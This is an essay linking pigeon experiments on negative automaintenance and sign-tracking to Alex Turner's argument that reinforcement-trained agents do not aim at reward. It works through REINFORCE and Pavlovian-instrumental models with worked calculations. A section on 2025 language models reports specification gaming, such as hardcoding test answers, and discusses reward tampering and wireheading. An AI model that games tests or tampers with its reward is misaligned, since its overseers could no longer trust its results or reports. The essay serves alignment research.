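# Sign-tracking and negative automaintenance in pigeons as evidence that reward is not the optimization target

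## Turner's claim about reward, and two kinds of conditioning

Since the late 1960s, psychologists have studied a habit in pigeons called negative automaintenance. A small disc on the cage wall, called the key, lights up in front of a hungry bird. A few seconds later a feeder offers grain, unless the bird has pecked the key. Many pigeons keep pecking, even though they lose food by doing so.

An animal that tried to get as much food as possible would not peck the key. Neither would an animal in which food merely strengthened whatever action came just before it, since here a peck brings no food. AI safety researchers have a related dispute about whether training by reward produces an agent that wants reward. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known argument that it does not.

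### Two kinds of conditioning

In Pavlovian (or classical) conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, and the outcome arrives whatever the animal does. *Conditioning and Learning*, an online textbook module from Noba, gives the example of people who can get hungry when they hear a bag of crisps open, because crisps have so often followed that sound. In instrumental (or operant) conditioning, the outcome depends on what the animal does. For example, someone playing a racing game tries a side street, finishes faster, and takes the same street next time. Edward Thorndike, who first studied this kind of learning, summarized it in the law of effect: behaviour tends to recur if its consequences are satisfying and to die away if they are annoying.

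Pavlovian and instrumental conditioning differ in how events are arranged, and the form of a response is a poor guide to which kind produced it. B. F. Skinner, who built the science of instrumental behaviour, thought that Pavlovian conditioning mattered mostly for glands and smooth muscle. His school worked chiefly with two movements, rats pressing levers and pigeons pecking keys. Lewon and Domjan (2026) recount in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* how it turned out that Pavlovian training can produce both movements. If a lit key regularly comes before food, pigeons start to peck it even though the food would come anyway, an effect called autoshaping.

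In negative automaintenance, the two kinds of learning conflict. The light still predicts food, which draws the bird to the key, but pecking the key cancels the food, which should teach the bird not to peck. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014) interpret the procedure this way in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, and note that some birds did learn to refrain.

### The argument of 2022

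Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program acts and an algorithm uses the resulting number, called the reward signal, to change the program. Food is an outcome in the world rather than a reward signal, though it may trigger a counterpart of that signal in the brain. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook describes the learner as acting "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Turner, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning and admits to having believed this too, thinks that such wording has misled the field about what a trained agent tries to achieve.

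A "reward optimizer" in Turner's sense must not only get a lot of reward but also reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, it would choose the rewarding signal without pizza over pizza without the signal. Because this is a test of choices, an agent could pass it without explicitly representing reward.

Turner's main illustration is a diner eating pizza with friends. The diner takes a bite, the taste triggers reward in the brain, and credit assignment begins, the process that determines which earlier thoughts or actions an update strengthens or weakens. Thoughts such as that the friends will be fun, that the shop is close, or that a hungry person should eat the slice near their mouth become more likely in similar situations. None of these thoughts is about reward, so no thought about reward is strengthened. Turner allows an exception for a diner who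 sits there thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be. That thought is active when the reward arrives, so credit assignment strengthens it, and the diner comes to care slightly more about reward for its own sake. Taken far enough, this leads to wireheading, which means pursuing the reward signal directly and skipping whatever used to produce it. The argument therefore depends on an assumption about what is going on in the agent when reward arrives.

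The training methods that Turner has in mind are policy gradient methods, which make actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. In REINFORCE, the simplest of them, the adjustment after an action is

change in θ = α · R · ∇θ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, θ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the agent, α sets the step size, and R is the reward that followed. The gradient term gives the direction to move θ to make action a more likely. R scales the step, and reverses it when negative. Nothing in the formula requires the agent to perceive R or want it. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, REINFORCE and its relatives PPO and GRPO are the kind of algorithm that popularized training language models on human judgements.

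Turner proposes replacing the word "reward", which suggests pleasure, with "cognition-updater". In one example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the routines that were running at the time, for recognizing rubbish, gripping it and carrying it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but Turner asks why it would, since its training has never strengthened a routine aimed at button presses. A robot that cares about tidying also has a reason to avoid the button, because it can foresee that pressing it would train it to press buttons instead of tidying. Turner thinks that people mostly decline to wirehead for the same reason.

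Turner argues that training can favour agents that collect reward without producing agents that want it. Evolution selected for the spread of genes but did not produce people who make that their aim, so the step from "selected for X" to "aims at X" has failed at least once. Turner also points out that selection for reward is equally selection for whatever accompanies reward. Suppose an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. An agent that wants reward, one that wants to reach the goal and one that likes red things will all score the same. This removes the presumption in favour of the agent that wants reward, but it does not show that training is more likely to produce one of the others. For that, Turner relies on the robot's reason for avoiding the button, and on a guess that an agent will come to care about things like rubbish before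 it has any thoughts about reward.

Turner argues that convergence theorems don't show that real agents will maximize reward. These theorems give conditions under which a learning algorithm must end at the policy that collects the most reward. His example is value iteration, which estimates a value for every state of the world and passes value backwards from each state to the states that lead to it. If one distant state holds an enormous reward, its value spreads back until the best action now is to set out for that state. A person who learned this way would end up crossing the world for cocaine. Turner's explanation for why people don't is that the theorems assume exploration that no real agent carries out. An agent that tried every action even once would soon be dead, and one that never tries the drug, or the button, never receives the update that would train it to seek them.

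Turner has since narrowed the essay. In November 2022, Turner withdrew the statement that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, saying this was not generally true, and wrote instead that training uses reward to make certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which do not plan with an explicit model of what each action would lead to. Turner expects the lesson to apply to many systems that do plan, but not to AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximizer. Turner also grants that some people care about reward for its own sake, and considers them the strongest evidence against the essay's claim.

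Turner argues from examples involving pizza, rubbish and evolution, and does not discuss pigeons. The 2022 essay discusses conditioning only in an appendix, where Turner quotes a survey's statement that animals in instrumental conditioning "learn to choose actions to obtain rewards" as an example of the mistake.

### What Turner kept in 2025

Turner made two claims in 2022 and now counts three. One is that reward is not by definition the agent's goal. Training an agent with reinforcement learning does not settle what it pursues, so anyone who thinks it pursues reward has to argue for that. Another is that reward functions, in realistic settings, do not express goals. A utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are, whereas Turner compares reward to a reinforcement schedule. Engineers often give extra reward for intermediate steps, a practice known as reward shaping, without thinking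 those steps valuable in themselves. The third claim is a prediction that systems trained by reinforcement learning will not mainly pursue the reward signal. Turner points out that the other two claims could still be true if this prediction is wrong.

By 2025 language models were cheating on programming tests often enough that people asked Turner whether the prediction had already failed. Turner's reply, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), distinguishes two meanings of "reward hacking". One is specification gaming, which is scoring well by a route the designer did not intend, such as hardcoding the answers to the tests. The other is pursuing the reward itself, for instance by overwriting the function that computes it. Turner judged that people had observed "basically pure specification gaming", about which Turner had predicted nothing in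 the original essay. Some readers doubted that the distinction would matter much once a model is in use, when there may be no reward signal left to overwrite.

Turner stands by the claim about definitions and the claim about goals, and holds that the evidence up to December 2025 supports the prediction as well. But one argument for the prediction no longer holds. In 2022 Turner argued that reward can strengthen only the thoughts an agent already has, that an agent early in training doesn't know about reward, and that it will have formed other values by the time it learns about it. Language models, however, train on enormous amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins, so they already have the concept of reward. A thought about reward may then be active from the first update, as it was in the diner who thought about how rewarding the pizza would be.

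For this reason, Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He has two other reasons. Models may learn from their training data the stereotype that clever AIs pursue reward, and then act it out. It also looks fairly easy to deliberately instruct or train a language model to put reward first.

The remaining claim is a forecast that no system will spontaneously become a reward optimizer, and it comes with criteria for settling it. The forecast fails if a published result shows a system that, given a clear choice between increasing the reward signal without doing the task and doing the task without the increase, chooses the increase more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks. The preference must come from standard training, with no instruction to maximize reward and no demonstrations of doing so, and the system must try to influence the signal itself.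 A stricter companion forecast adds a check that the behaviour does not simply come from text about misbehaving AIs. These criteria are demanding, since a model that cheated on every task but never tampered with the reward signal itself would not meet them.

### The exchange about behaviourism

An agent that repeats behaviour that reward has strengthened, without aiming at reward, resembles the animals of mid-century behaviourist psychology. Beren Millidge, who has worked on reinforcement learning and the neuroscience of decisions, made this comparison in a footnote to *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* (2022).

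Shard theory is the research programme that grew up around Turner's claim. It treats a trained agent as a collection of routines, or shards, that past reward has strengthened and that particular situations trigger. *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) gives the example of a baby who happens to get a lollipop onto his tongue. The sugar triggers a hardwired circuit, which might strengthen every computation that started in the past 30 seconds. This method is crude, so it also strengthens twitches that happened to occur in that time. But twitches do not reliably get the baby lollipops, so the theory predicts that they will survive at most as tics.

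In a footnote, Millidge describes much of this as "people reinventing behaviourism, except this time programming agents for which it is true". The behaviourists' animals never optimized for reward either; they only displayed conditioned behaviours associated with reward in the past. Millidge adds that some Pavlovian experiments might be interesting to run on artificial agents.

Turner replied in the comments that behaviourism is wrong and that shard theory differs from it in an important way. The reply included some notes that Turner said were written after a few minutes' reading about behaviourism. In the behaviourist account, a person who burns a hand on a stove becomes less likely to touch stoves. Turner objects that credit assignment works on the current state of the brain and has no access to the stove, so someone who somehow believed they were trying to ride a bicycle when the pain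 came would become wary of bicycles. Turner concludes that reinforcement acts on thoughts and affects behaviour only through them, but concedes that "radical behaviourism", which counts thoughts as behaviour, comes closer to this view.

Another commenter thought the criticism fitted only some behaviourists, and brought up *Don't Shoot the Dog* by Karen Pryor, an animal trainer in the behaviourist tradition who writes freely about what animals have understood. Pryor describes a mare being trained to prick her ears. The mare had grasped that a click meant grain and that her ears had something to do with it, so she tried one ear forward, then the other, then both flopped out sideways, until she put both forward together and heard the click.

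Turner's point about the bicycle is a fair objection to any theory based only on outward behaviour, but it makes Turner's own view harder to test on animals. Unlike the law of effect, a law about thoughts cannot predict pecks without some account of what was going on in the pigeon, and the experimenters could record only what the bird did.

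## What the pigeon experiments found

### Autoshaping

In the 1960s, experimenters usually trained pigeons to peck a key by shaping, which meant giving a bird grain first for turning towards the key, then for moving closer, and finally only for pecking it. Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins (1968) tested whether they could skip this step. In their basic procedure, they lit the key for eight seconds and then offered grain for four, whatever the bird had done. Each bird went through 160 of these trials in two sessions. Lewon and Domjan report that 68 of the 70 birds pecked the key at some point, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40.

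The grain could have rewarded the pecks by accident. Wasserman, a psychologist who also studied autoshaping, describes Brown and Jenkins as following up Skinner's work on superstition. Skinner had fed hungry pigeons regardless of what they did, and the birds had developed odd habits such as turning in circles. He thought the food strengthened whatever a bird happened to be doing when the food arrived. Pecking at a lit key could be another such habit.

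Accidental reward cannot explain a bird's first peck, because there is no earlier peck for the grain to strengthen. Brown and Jenkins therefore looked at when the first peck came. They compared birds that got the light before the grain with birds that got the grain first and birds that got the two at unrelated times. Birds in the last two groups did not reliably start pecking. So the pecking depended on the light coming before the food, and was not simply a reaction to a lit key or general restlessness in birds that had recently eaten.

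*Stimulus- and feeder-directed behavior in a long-box* (van Hest, van Haaren and colleagues, 1986) summarizes a similar comparison that Gamzu and Williams made in 1971. One group of pigeons got light and grain independently and at random, while the other never got grain without the light. A peck was equally likely to come just before grain by accident in both groups, but only the second group, for which the light predicted grain, pecked the key.

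### When a peck cancels the food

These comparisons explain how pecking starts better than they explain why it continues. Once a bird pecks regularly, grain repeatedly follows its pecks, which could be what keeps it pecking. An experimenter can rule this out by making sure grain never follows a peck. Fred Sheffield had already used such a rule with dogs, withholding food on any trial in which the dog salivated at the signal. According to Lewon and Domjan, a dog called Vicki kept salivating through 800 of these trials.

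Williams and Williams (1969), in *Auto-Maintenance in the Pigeon*, applied the rule to pecking. The key lit up for six seconds, but a peck immediately turned off the light and cancelled the grain.

Ten birds had the omission rule from their first trial. All ten started to peck, and nine kept pecking. Three other birds first had training in which grain followed their pecks. When the omission rule began, they pecked slightly less, but they were still pecking more than 1,000 trials later. The birds varied a great deal, and Lesaint and colleagues point out that only one, P19, collected more than 90 per cent of the available grain. Individual birds' pecking also rose and fell in waves.

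Under this rule, the share of trials on which a bird pecks is also the share of its food that it loses. Only P19 collected more than 90 per cent of the grain, so every other bird lost at least a tenth. In a later experiment, the least persistent pigeon pecked on 47 per cent of trials, and Schwartz notes in *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking* that 10 of the 13 birds in the original study pecked less than that. The middle bird of the 13 therefore lost between 10 and 47 per cent of its food, or between 5 and 23 feedings in a session of 50 trials. Even the smaller loss matters to a hungry animal. The simulated pigeons in the model by Lesaint and colleagues lose almost half of their food, so the model fits the most persistent birds better than the typical one.

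Williams and Williams ran a second experiment to test two simpler explanations for the pecking. A pigeon might peck the key because any sudden change attracts it. Or it might generalize, pecking the lit key because the key resembles something it already pecks, such as food in a feeder. Neither explanation was enough, since the key attracted pecks only if its light was paired with food at least some of the time.

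In the third experiment, two keys lit up and went off together. Pecking one cancelled the grain as before, while pecking the other did nothing. The pigeons still pecked, but mostly at the harmless key, so they kept more of their food. When the experimenters swapped the keys' functions without any signal, the birds soon moved their pecks to the key that had become harmless. The pigeons could evidently adjust where they pecked in response to what happened afterwards, even though most had not learned to stop pecking when they had only one key.

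The fourth experiment added a key that stayed lit all the time and changed position after each trial. Pecking it had no effect on the grain. When this was the only key, it attracted steady pecking, though some birds ignored it. But the birds largely neglected it whenever they also had a key that lit up shortly before the food, even if pecking that key cancelled the food. So to draw pecks away from the key that cancelled the food, a harmless key also had to light up shortly before the food.

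Reward could still explain the pecking. On trials without a peck, the light went off just as the grain arrived, so its going off might have become a small reward in itself. The birds could have earned that reward by pecking, because a peck also turned the light off. Schwartz tested this in 1972 with four pigeons that had never been in an experiment, kept at 80 per cent of their normal weight. He left the key lit while the birds ate, so that the light went off when the food ended. For two of the birds, he also kept the light on for the full six seconds whether or not they pecked.

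If the birds had been pecking to turn off the light, these changes should have reduced their pecking. Instead they pecked more than most of the earlier birds had. Two birds could still turn off the light by pecking, and they pecked on 47 and 50 per cent of trials. The other two could not, and they pecked on 65 and 66 per cent. All four lost between about half and two-thirds of their food. Four birds are too few to establish how common such losses are, but the results show that pecking can continue at a high rate without the hidden reward of turning off the light.

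### Walking away from the food

In a standard chamber, the key is close to the feeder (12.5 centimetres above it in Schwartz's apparatus). A bird that approaches the key is also approaching the feeder, so it is hard to tell whether the key or the feeder attracts it.

Eliot Hearst and Herbert Jenkins (1974) put the light at one end of a long box and the feeder at the other. When the light came on, their pigeons went to it and pecked it, although they then had to travel back to eat. Pecking did not cancel the grain, but the feeder offered it only briefly, so the birds often returned too late and missed it.

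Hearst and Jenkins called this sign-tracking. Their definition, which van Hest and colleagues quote, covers behaviour "directed toward or away from a stimulus" because of the stimulus's relation to the reinforcer (food) or its absence, so it includes backing away from a light that signals no food. Most later writers use the term only for approaching and touching a cue that predicts reward. Going to the place where the reward will arrive is called goal-tracking.

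Pigeons do not always choose the light over the feeder. Van Hest and colleagues tested 12 birds in a box with the light and feeder 60 centimetres apart. Six got grain at regular intervals and six at irregular ones. The experimenters also varied how long the light was on, from the whole interval between feedings to the last 15 per cent of it.

The birds went to the light most when it was brief and the feedings were irregular. Under those conditions, five of the six birds pecked the key, on roughly a third of trials. None of the birds with regular feedings pecked it, and they spent more of their time near the feeder. Van Hest's group suggest that these birds learned nothing new from the light, because the food always came at the same end of the box and at a predictable time. However, all the birds had started with the longest light, so those with regular feedings may have formed a habit of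 waiting by the feeder before they saw the brief one.

An earlier experiment by Wasserman supports the same conclusion. Pigeons kept in total darkness between trials tended to peck at the feeder rather than the key. Lighting the key also brightened the dark chamber around it, so the general change in brightness predicted the food just as well as the key did.

The 1986 experiment did not reproduce the loss of food. Its feeder waited up to 15 seconds for the bird, and the four seconds of eating began only once the bird had put its head in, so a bird could walk to the light and back without missing a meal. The results therefore show under what conditions a light attracts pigeons, but not how much food they will give up to reach it.

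### How well the omission rule works

Pigeons peck less when a peck cancels the food, but they often do not stop entirely. How much they still peck depends on the bird and the procedure.

A pigeon that pecks under the omission rule loses grain, so food follows the light less often and the light becomes a weaker signal. That could reduce pecking even if the bird had learned nothing about the consequences of a peck, so it is not enough to compare these birds with birds that get food on every trial. In 1972, Schwartz and Williams controlled for this in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance* by giving each of eight pigeons two kinds of trial. When the key was red, a peck cancelled the grain. When it was white, pecks had no effect, and the experimenters delivered grain only as often as the bird had obtained it on red trials, so food followed both colours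 equally often.

All eight birds pecked substantially more at the white key, and they also preferred white on occasional trials with both colours present. When the experimenters swapped the roles of the two colours, the birds' behaviour changed accordingly. The pigeons were therefore sensitive to the consequences of their pecks, even though they continued to peck the red key. It is less clear how much of the difference came from the omission rule reducing pecks at red, because grain could still arrive soon after a peck at white, and this accidental reward may have increased pecking there.

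Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen (2006) argued for a stronger conclusion, that omission training is effective. As Lesaint and colleagues describe the results, pecking fell significantly, and the pecks that remained did not differ significantly from those that pigeons make after extinction, a procedure in which the light stops predicting food. Pigeons still peck occasionally after extinction, apparently to explore, so a similar number of pecks under the omission rule would not need a special explanation. The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two levels are the same, but these birds were clearly much less persistent than most of those in the 1969 study.

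In the 1969 experiment the first peck turned off the light, while in 2006 the light stayed on for a fixed time and food came only if the bird did not peck during that time. A pigeon in the 2006 experiment could therefore peck several times in one trial, so the raw numbers of pecks are not comparable. Schwartz also trained two birds with a light that stayed on for a fixed time, and they pecked on about two-thirds of trials, so this procedure does not always lead to restraint. However, his key stayed lit during feeding, which may have strengthened the link between light and food.

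In another laboratory, seven of 12 pigeons never took up pecking under the omission rule. Four of the five that did peck then went through a version in which a peck could not immediately turn off the light, and three of them stopped. This suggests that turning off the light had been rewarding those three birds, an explanation that Schwartz's results seemed to exclude. Both experiments were small, and the explanation may be true of only some pigeons.

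Lesaint and colleagues suggest that differences between individual birds may also explain part of the conflict. Their model can reproduce both sets of results if most of the 1969 pigeons were sign-trackers, while P19 and the 2006 pigeons were goal-trackers. They set the model's parameters by hand to match each result and used the same simulated task for both experiments, although the procedures differed. The simulation therefore shows that such a difference between birds would be enough to produce both results, but it is not evidence that the two laboratories had different kinds of birds.

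Pigeons can hold back from pecking for long periods if the training builds up to it. Andrews and Zentall (2018), in *To peck or not peck*, gave 12 pigeons a schedule in which food arrived only after ten seconds without a peck, and each peck restarted the timer. The required pause started at one second and gradually increased. By the end of each of the first two phases, the birds were pecking only about 0.6 or 0.7 times per trial. On a matched schedule that required a single peck once the time was up, they pecked 10 to 12 times per trial.

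This procedure punished pecking more mildly than the omission rule does, because a peck only delayed the food. Trials lasted about 11 seconds on average, so pecking delayed the food by roughly a second. When the birds could choose between the schedules, six of the 12 preferred the one that required them not to peck, and none preferred the one that required pecking. The other six showed no clear preference, apparently because they cared more about which side the key was on. Negative automaintenance therefore does not show that pigeons enjoy pecking for its own sake or are unable to withhold it.

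A low peck count can also hide much other behaviour. Eldridge and Pear (1987) tracked pigeons' movements during autoshaping and omission training, not just their contacts with the key. According to Behaviorist Book Club's summary of *Topographical variations in behavior during autoshaping, automaintenance, and omission training*, the omission rule reduced pecks, but the birds kept approaching the key and thrusting their heads towards it. The switch behind a key registers only pecks that land, so a pigeon that stops just short of the key gets its grain and produces the same record as one waiting at the feeder.

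## Why the birds keep pecking

### What learning from reward alone predicts

We can use the REINFORCE formula to predict what happens under the omission rule. Suppose a simulated pigeon has one adjustable number, θ, and pecks the lit key with probability p = σ(θ). The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Grain counts as a reward of 1 and no grain as 0. The pigeon gets grain only on trials when it doesn't peck, so its expected reward is 1 − p.

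After a peck the reward is 0, and the formula leaves θ where it was. After a trial without a peck the reward is 1, and θ moves by −αp, which makes pecking less likely. Trials of this kind make up a share 1 − p of the total, so on average

change in θ per trial = −α · p(1 − p)

This is negative whenever p lies between 0 and 1, so pecking dies out. With a step size α of 0.1, a simulated bird that starts by pecking on 95 per cent of trials is down to about 1.5 per cent after 1,000 trials.

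Slow learning cannot explain the ten birds in the 1969 study that had the omission rule from their first trial. A smaller step size would slow the decline in pecking, so a slow learner could look persistent for a while, but these birds had no habit of pecking the key to begin with. Their pecking increased, whereas θ never increases under this formula. Something other than the grain that followed their actions must have started them pecking.

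### A hidden reward

Perhaps a peck brings a reward other than grain, such as the light going off. Or the light may have become a conditioned reinforcer, meaning that it has become rewarding itself because food so often followed it.

If each peck earns a hidden reward worth h, the average change in θ becomes −α(1 − h)p(1 − p). Pecking then increases only if h is greater than 1, so the hidden reward must be worth more than a whole feeding. This is more plausible because the hidden reward is immediate, while the grain may be several seconds away. But if h stays above 1, the bird ends up pecking on every trial. For pecking to settle at an intermediate rate, the hidden reward has to shrink as food becomes rarer, as the value of a conditioned reinforcer plausibly would. For example, if h is twice the share of trials that end in food, pecking settles at half of all trials.

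The best evidence for a hidden reward comes from the three pigeons that stopped pecking once a peck no longer turned off the light immediately. For another persistent bird, the experimenters instead changed the trials without a peck so that the light no longer went off just as the food arrived. This bird stopped pecking too, as we would expect if the light's going off had been rewarding because it coincided with food.

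Schwartz got the opposite result in 1972. Birds that could not turn off the light by pecking still pecked on at least half of trials. A hidden reward may therefore have kept some pigeons pecking, but others evidently did not need it. Such a reward also doesn't explain why the pecks take a particular form.

### A feeding response to predicted food

According to the Pavlovian explanation, food never follows a peck under the omission rule, but it still follows the light whenever the bird doesn't peck. The bird therefore learns to expect food when the light comes on, and that expectation triggers an inborn feeding response, which in a pigeon is pecking.

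If this is right, the response to the light should depend on what the light predicts. For *The Form of the Auto-Shaped Response with Food or Water Reinforcers*, Jenkins and Moore (1973) filmed pigeons with high-speed cameras, measured how hard the birds struck the key, and asked judges to rate the movements. When grain followed the light, hungry birds pecked the key as they would peck grain, while thirsty birds that received water made movements like drinking.

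Hunger and thirst alone might have produced this difference, so Jenkins and Moore also tested birds that were both hungry and thirsty. One light signalled food and another signalled water, in random order. Most of the birds made eating movements at the food light and drinking movements at the water light. Their hunger and thirst were the same on both kinds of trial, so the difference must have come from what each light predicted. Accidental reward is an unlikely explanation because it could have strengthened either movement at either light.

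Those birds lost nothing by pecking. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, measured pecks under the omission rule and found that almost all lasted less than 20 milliseconds. Pecks generally lasted two to five times as long on schedules that gave food for a certain number of pecks or for a peck after a certain time. A pigeon's first pecks at a key were short under every procedure. Rewarding some pecks and not others changed the frequency of long pecks but not of short ones.

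Schwartz and Williams proposed that short pecks are part of the pigeon's normal feeding and that food increases them directly, while long pecks depend on their consequences. The omission rule could then remove the long pecks and leave the short ones, which would explain why it reduces pecking without ending it. The proposal may also help explain their earlier finding that pigeons pecked less at a red key, where pecks cancelled food, than at a white key, where they did not. If accidental reward produced some long pecks at the white key, the birds could have pecked it more even though their short pecks were insensitive to consequences. This account of the earlier finding is a guess, and the distinction between short and long pecks does not by itself explain why pigeons move their pecks to a harmless key.

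In *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons*, Schwartz (1973) lit a key before either food or electric shock, and a peck at the key prevented whichever was due. When different colours signalled food and shock, the pigeons pecked on food trials and lost the food, but did not peck on shock trials and received the shock. A bird that learned only from consequences would have done the reverse. Schwartz concluded that biological predispositions often govern the key peck. A signal for shock plausibly suppresses a feeding response because threatened animals tend to withdraw or freeze.

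Other animals have similar trouble when they have to act against an inborn response. In one experiment, chicks had to run away from food to reach it, and they could not learn to do so. In 1961 the animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland described animals that learned to drop an object into a chute for food and later became unable to let go of it. Lesaint and colleagues mention that many people also had difficulty learning to earn a reward by withholding an action.

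However, the inborn response does not always copy what the animal does with the reward. When experimenters put water directly into pigeons' mouths, the birds mumbled and swallowed, but they did not simply repeat those movements in response to a signal for the water. Lewon and Domjan describe rats that licked and gnawed a lever that predicted food, but sniffed and pawed one that predicted rewarding brain stimulation. The response also depends on the type of signal. Rats approached a light that predicted food, but went to the food cup when they heard a clicker that predicted food. The Pavlovian explanation is therefore more convincing if the prediction of food triggers a range of food-seeking behaviour, some of it directed at the signal, than if the bird simply treats the key as grain.

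### Attraction to the signal

The long-box experiments suggest another possibility, that the light itself becomes attractive. Researchers have studied this mostly in rats, using a lever that slides into the cage shortly before food arrives. Some rats go to the lever and gnaw it (sign-trackers), while others go to the food tray and wait (goal-trackers).

*A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (Flagel, Clark and colleagues, 2011) studied two lines of rats, one bred to move about more in a new place and the other to move about less. A lever appeared for eight seconds, followed by a food pellet whatever the rat did. Rats from the more active line became sign-trackers, and those from the less active line became goal-trackers. Both lines learned their responses at the same rate. Rats that received the lever and the food at unrelated times learned neither response.

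The researchers then let the rats make the lever appear for two seconds, without food, by poking their noses into a hole. Rats from both lines poked this hole more often than a hole that did nothing, but the difference was larger in the sign-trackers. The lever had therefore become a reward in its own right, especially for the rats that approached it.

This finding partly supports the idea of a hidden reward, since animals can come to work for a signal for food. But it does not make pecking under the omission rule more rewarding. In the 1969 procedure, a peck turned the light off, so a pigeon that liked the light would have lost it by pecking. In Schwartz's version with a fixed light, pecking did not bring more light. Being near the light could still have rewarded the approach, though not the final peck.

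Flagel and colleagues also measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation. In the sign-trackers, the burst of dopamine at the lever grew over six sessions and the burst at the food shrank. We would expect this pattern if dopamine carried a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Many reinforcement learning algorithms use this error to update their estimates. In the goal-trackers, neither burst changed this way, although these rats had learned just as well when food was coming. There were only five rats of each kind, but the researchers found the same patterns in 11 ordinary rats.

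In another experiment, rats received a drug that blocks dopamine receptors before each of their first seven sessions. The drug suppressed both kinds of response. On the eighth day, without the drug, rats from the goal-tracking line went to the food tray as readily as rats that had never received it, so they had evidently learned while drugged. Rats from the sign-tracking line still did not approach the lever as undrugged rats did. Flagel and colleagues infer that rats need normal dopamine to become attracted to a signal, but not to learn what it predicts. The evidence for this is less complete in the sign-tracking line. Its drugged rats did not learn to go to the food tray either, so it is unclear how much they had learned about the lever.

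Later experiments used light to switch off dopamine neurons only while the signal was present. According to Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026), in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, this too disrupted the learning of sign-tracking but left goal-tracking intact. They favour the theory of incentive salience, which holds that dopamine makes a signal wanted. They cite experiments in which raising dopamine immediately made a strongly unpleasant signal attractive, without any new learning. Some models combine the two views by proposing that signals become attractive through prediction errors.

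The details are still unsettled. *Dopamine receptor sensitivity and Pavlovian conditioned approach* reports that sensitivity of the D2 dopamine receptor predicted how much rats sign-tracked but not how much they goal-tracked. An earlier study found that the gene for that receptor was more active in goal-trackers, which is hard to reconcile with this result, although gene activity and receptor sensitivity are different measurements. Acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, is also involved. Datta, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond dopamine*, review an experiment in which rats lost their food if they moved the lever. Blocking one type of acetylcholine receptor helped the rats adapt from the start. Blocking a second type made them engage more with the lever at first and adapt better later.

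Except in that last experiment, the rats described here lost no food by approaching the lever, so the dopamine results explain the attraction better than they explain why it persists when approaching means losing food. However, Heck and colleagues report that sign-trackers also keep approaching the signal when the food has become less palatable or has stopped coming, while goal-trackers adjust more readily. If pigeons work similarly, attraction could bring a bird to the key, and its inborn feeding response could make it peck.

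### How pecking can settle at a middling rate

Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, put the conflict between Pavlovian and instrumental learning into a reinforcement learning model. The simulated pigeon keeps three running averages. One, v, is the food it gets per trial, whatever it does. The other two are the food it gets when it pecks, q(peck), and the food it gets when it refrains, q(refrain). After each trial, v moves a fraction η of the way towards the outcome r, which is 1 for food and 0 for none:

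new v = v + η(r − v)

The average for the action the bird has just taken changes in the same way. With instrumental learning alone, the bird would peck with probability σ(β[q(peck) − q(refrain)]), where β sets how strongly it favours the better action. Since q(peck) goes to 0 and q(refrain) goes to 1, a bird with β = 5 would end up pecking on fewer than 1 per cent of trials.

Dayan and colleagues then add a push towards pecking that is proportional to v, the food the bird expects. A weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the Pavlovian push relative to the instrumental comparison:

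p = σ(β[(1 − ω)(q(peck) − q(refrain)) + ωv])

The push does not depend on what pecking achieves. If pigeons instinctively held still when they expected food, the same push would help them obey the omission rule. In ordinary training, where a peck earns food, the push speeds up learning. This fits the finding that autoshaping produces reliable pecking faster than rewarding only the trials with a peck.

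The following simplified case illustrates where the behaviour ends up. Once learning has finished, q(peck) is 0 and q(refrain) is 1. Food comes on every trial without a peck, so v is 1 − p, and the equation becomes

p = σ(β[ω(1 − p) − (1 − ω)])

The pecking rate p appears on both sides because pecking determines how much food the bird expects, and that expectation in turn affects pecking. Solving the equation with β = 5 gives these rates:

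| Pavlovian weight ω | Trials with a peck | Trials with food |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 76% | 24% |

If the bird with a weight of 0.8 never pecked, food would follow every light, the push would be at its strongest, and the equation would give a 95 per cent chance of a peck. If it pecked on 95 per cent of trials, food would almost never follow the light, the push would nearly vanish, and the chance of a peck would fall to about 31 per cent. The two effects balance when the bird pecks on 62 per cent of trials. Even a bird with a weight of 1, which ignores consequences entirely, doesn't peck every time, because if it did, it would have no food to expect.

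In this model, the bird's estimates of what each action brings are exactly right. It has learned that pecking loses food, but it still pecks because a Pavlovian push to peck competes with its learned comparison of the actions. Dayan and colleagues suggest that the instrumental and Pavlovian systems may both be directed at food, but that the Pavlovian system has only a few rigid ways of getting it, mainly approaching things and withdrawing from them.

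Adding a Pavlovian push to the REINFORCE bird would not make its pecking persist. As long as the bird sometimes pecks and sometimes gets food for refraining, θ keeps falling without limit, so it eventually outweighs the limited push and pecking dies out. In the model by Dayan and colleagues, the pressure against pecking cannot grow beyond a fixed size, because the difference between food and no food is never more than 1. The model's persistent pecking therefore depends on this limit as well as on the push.

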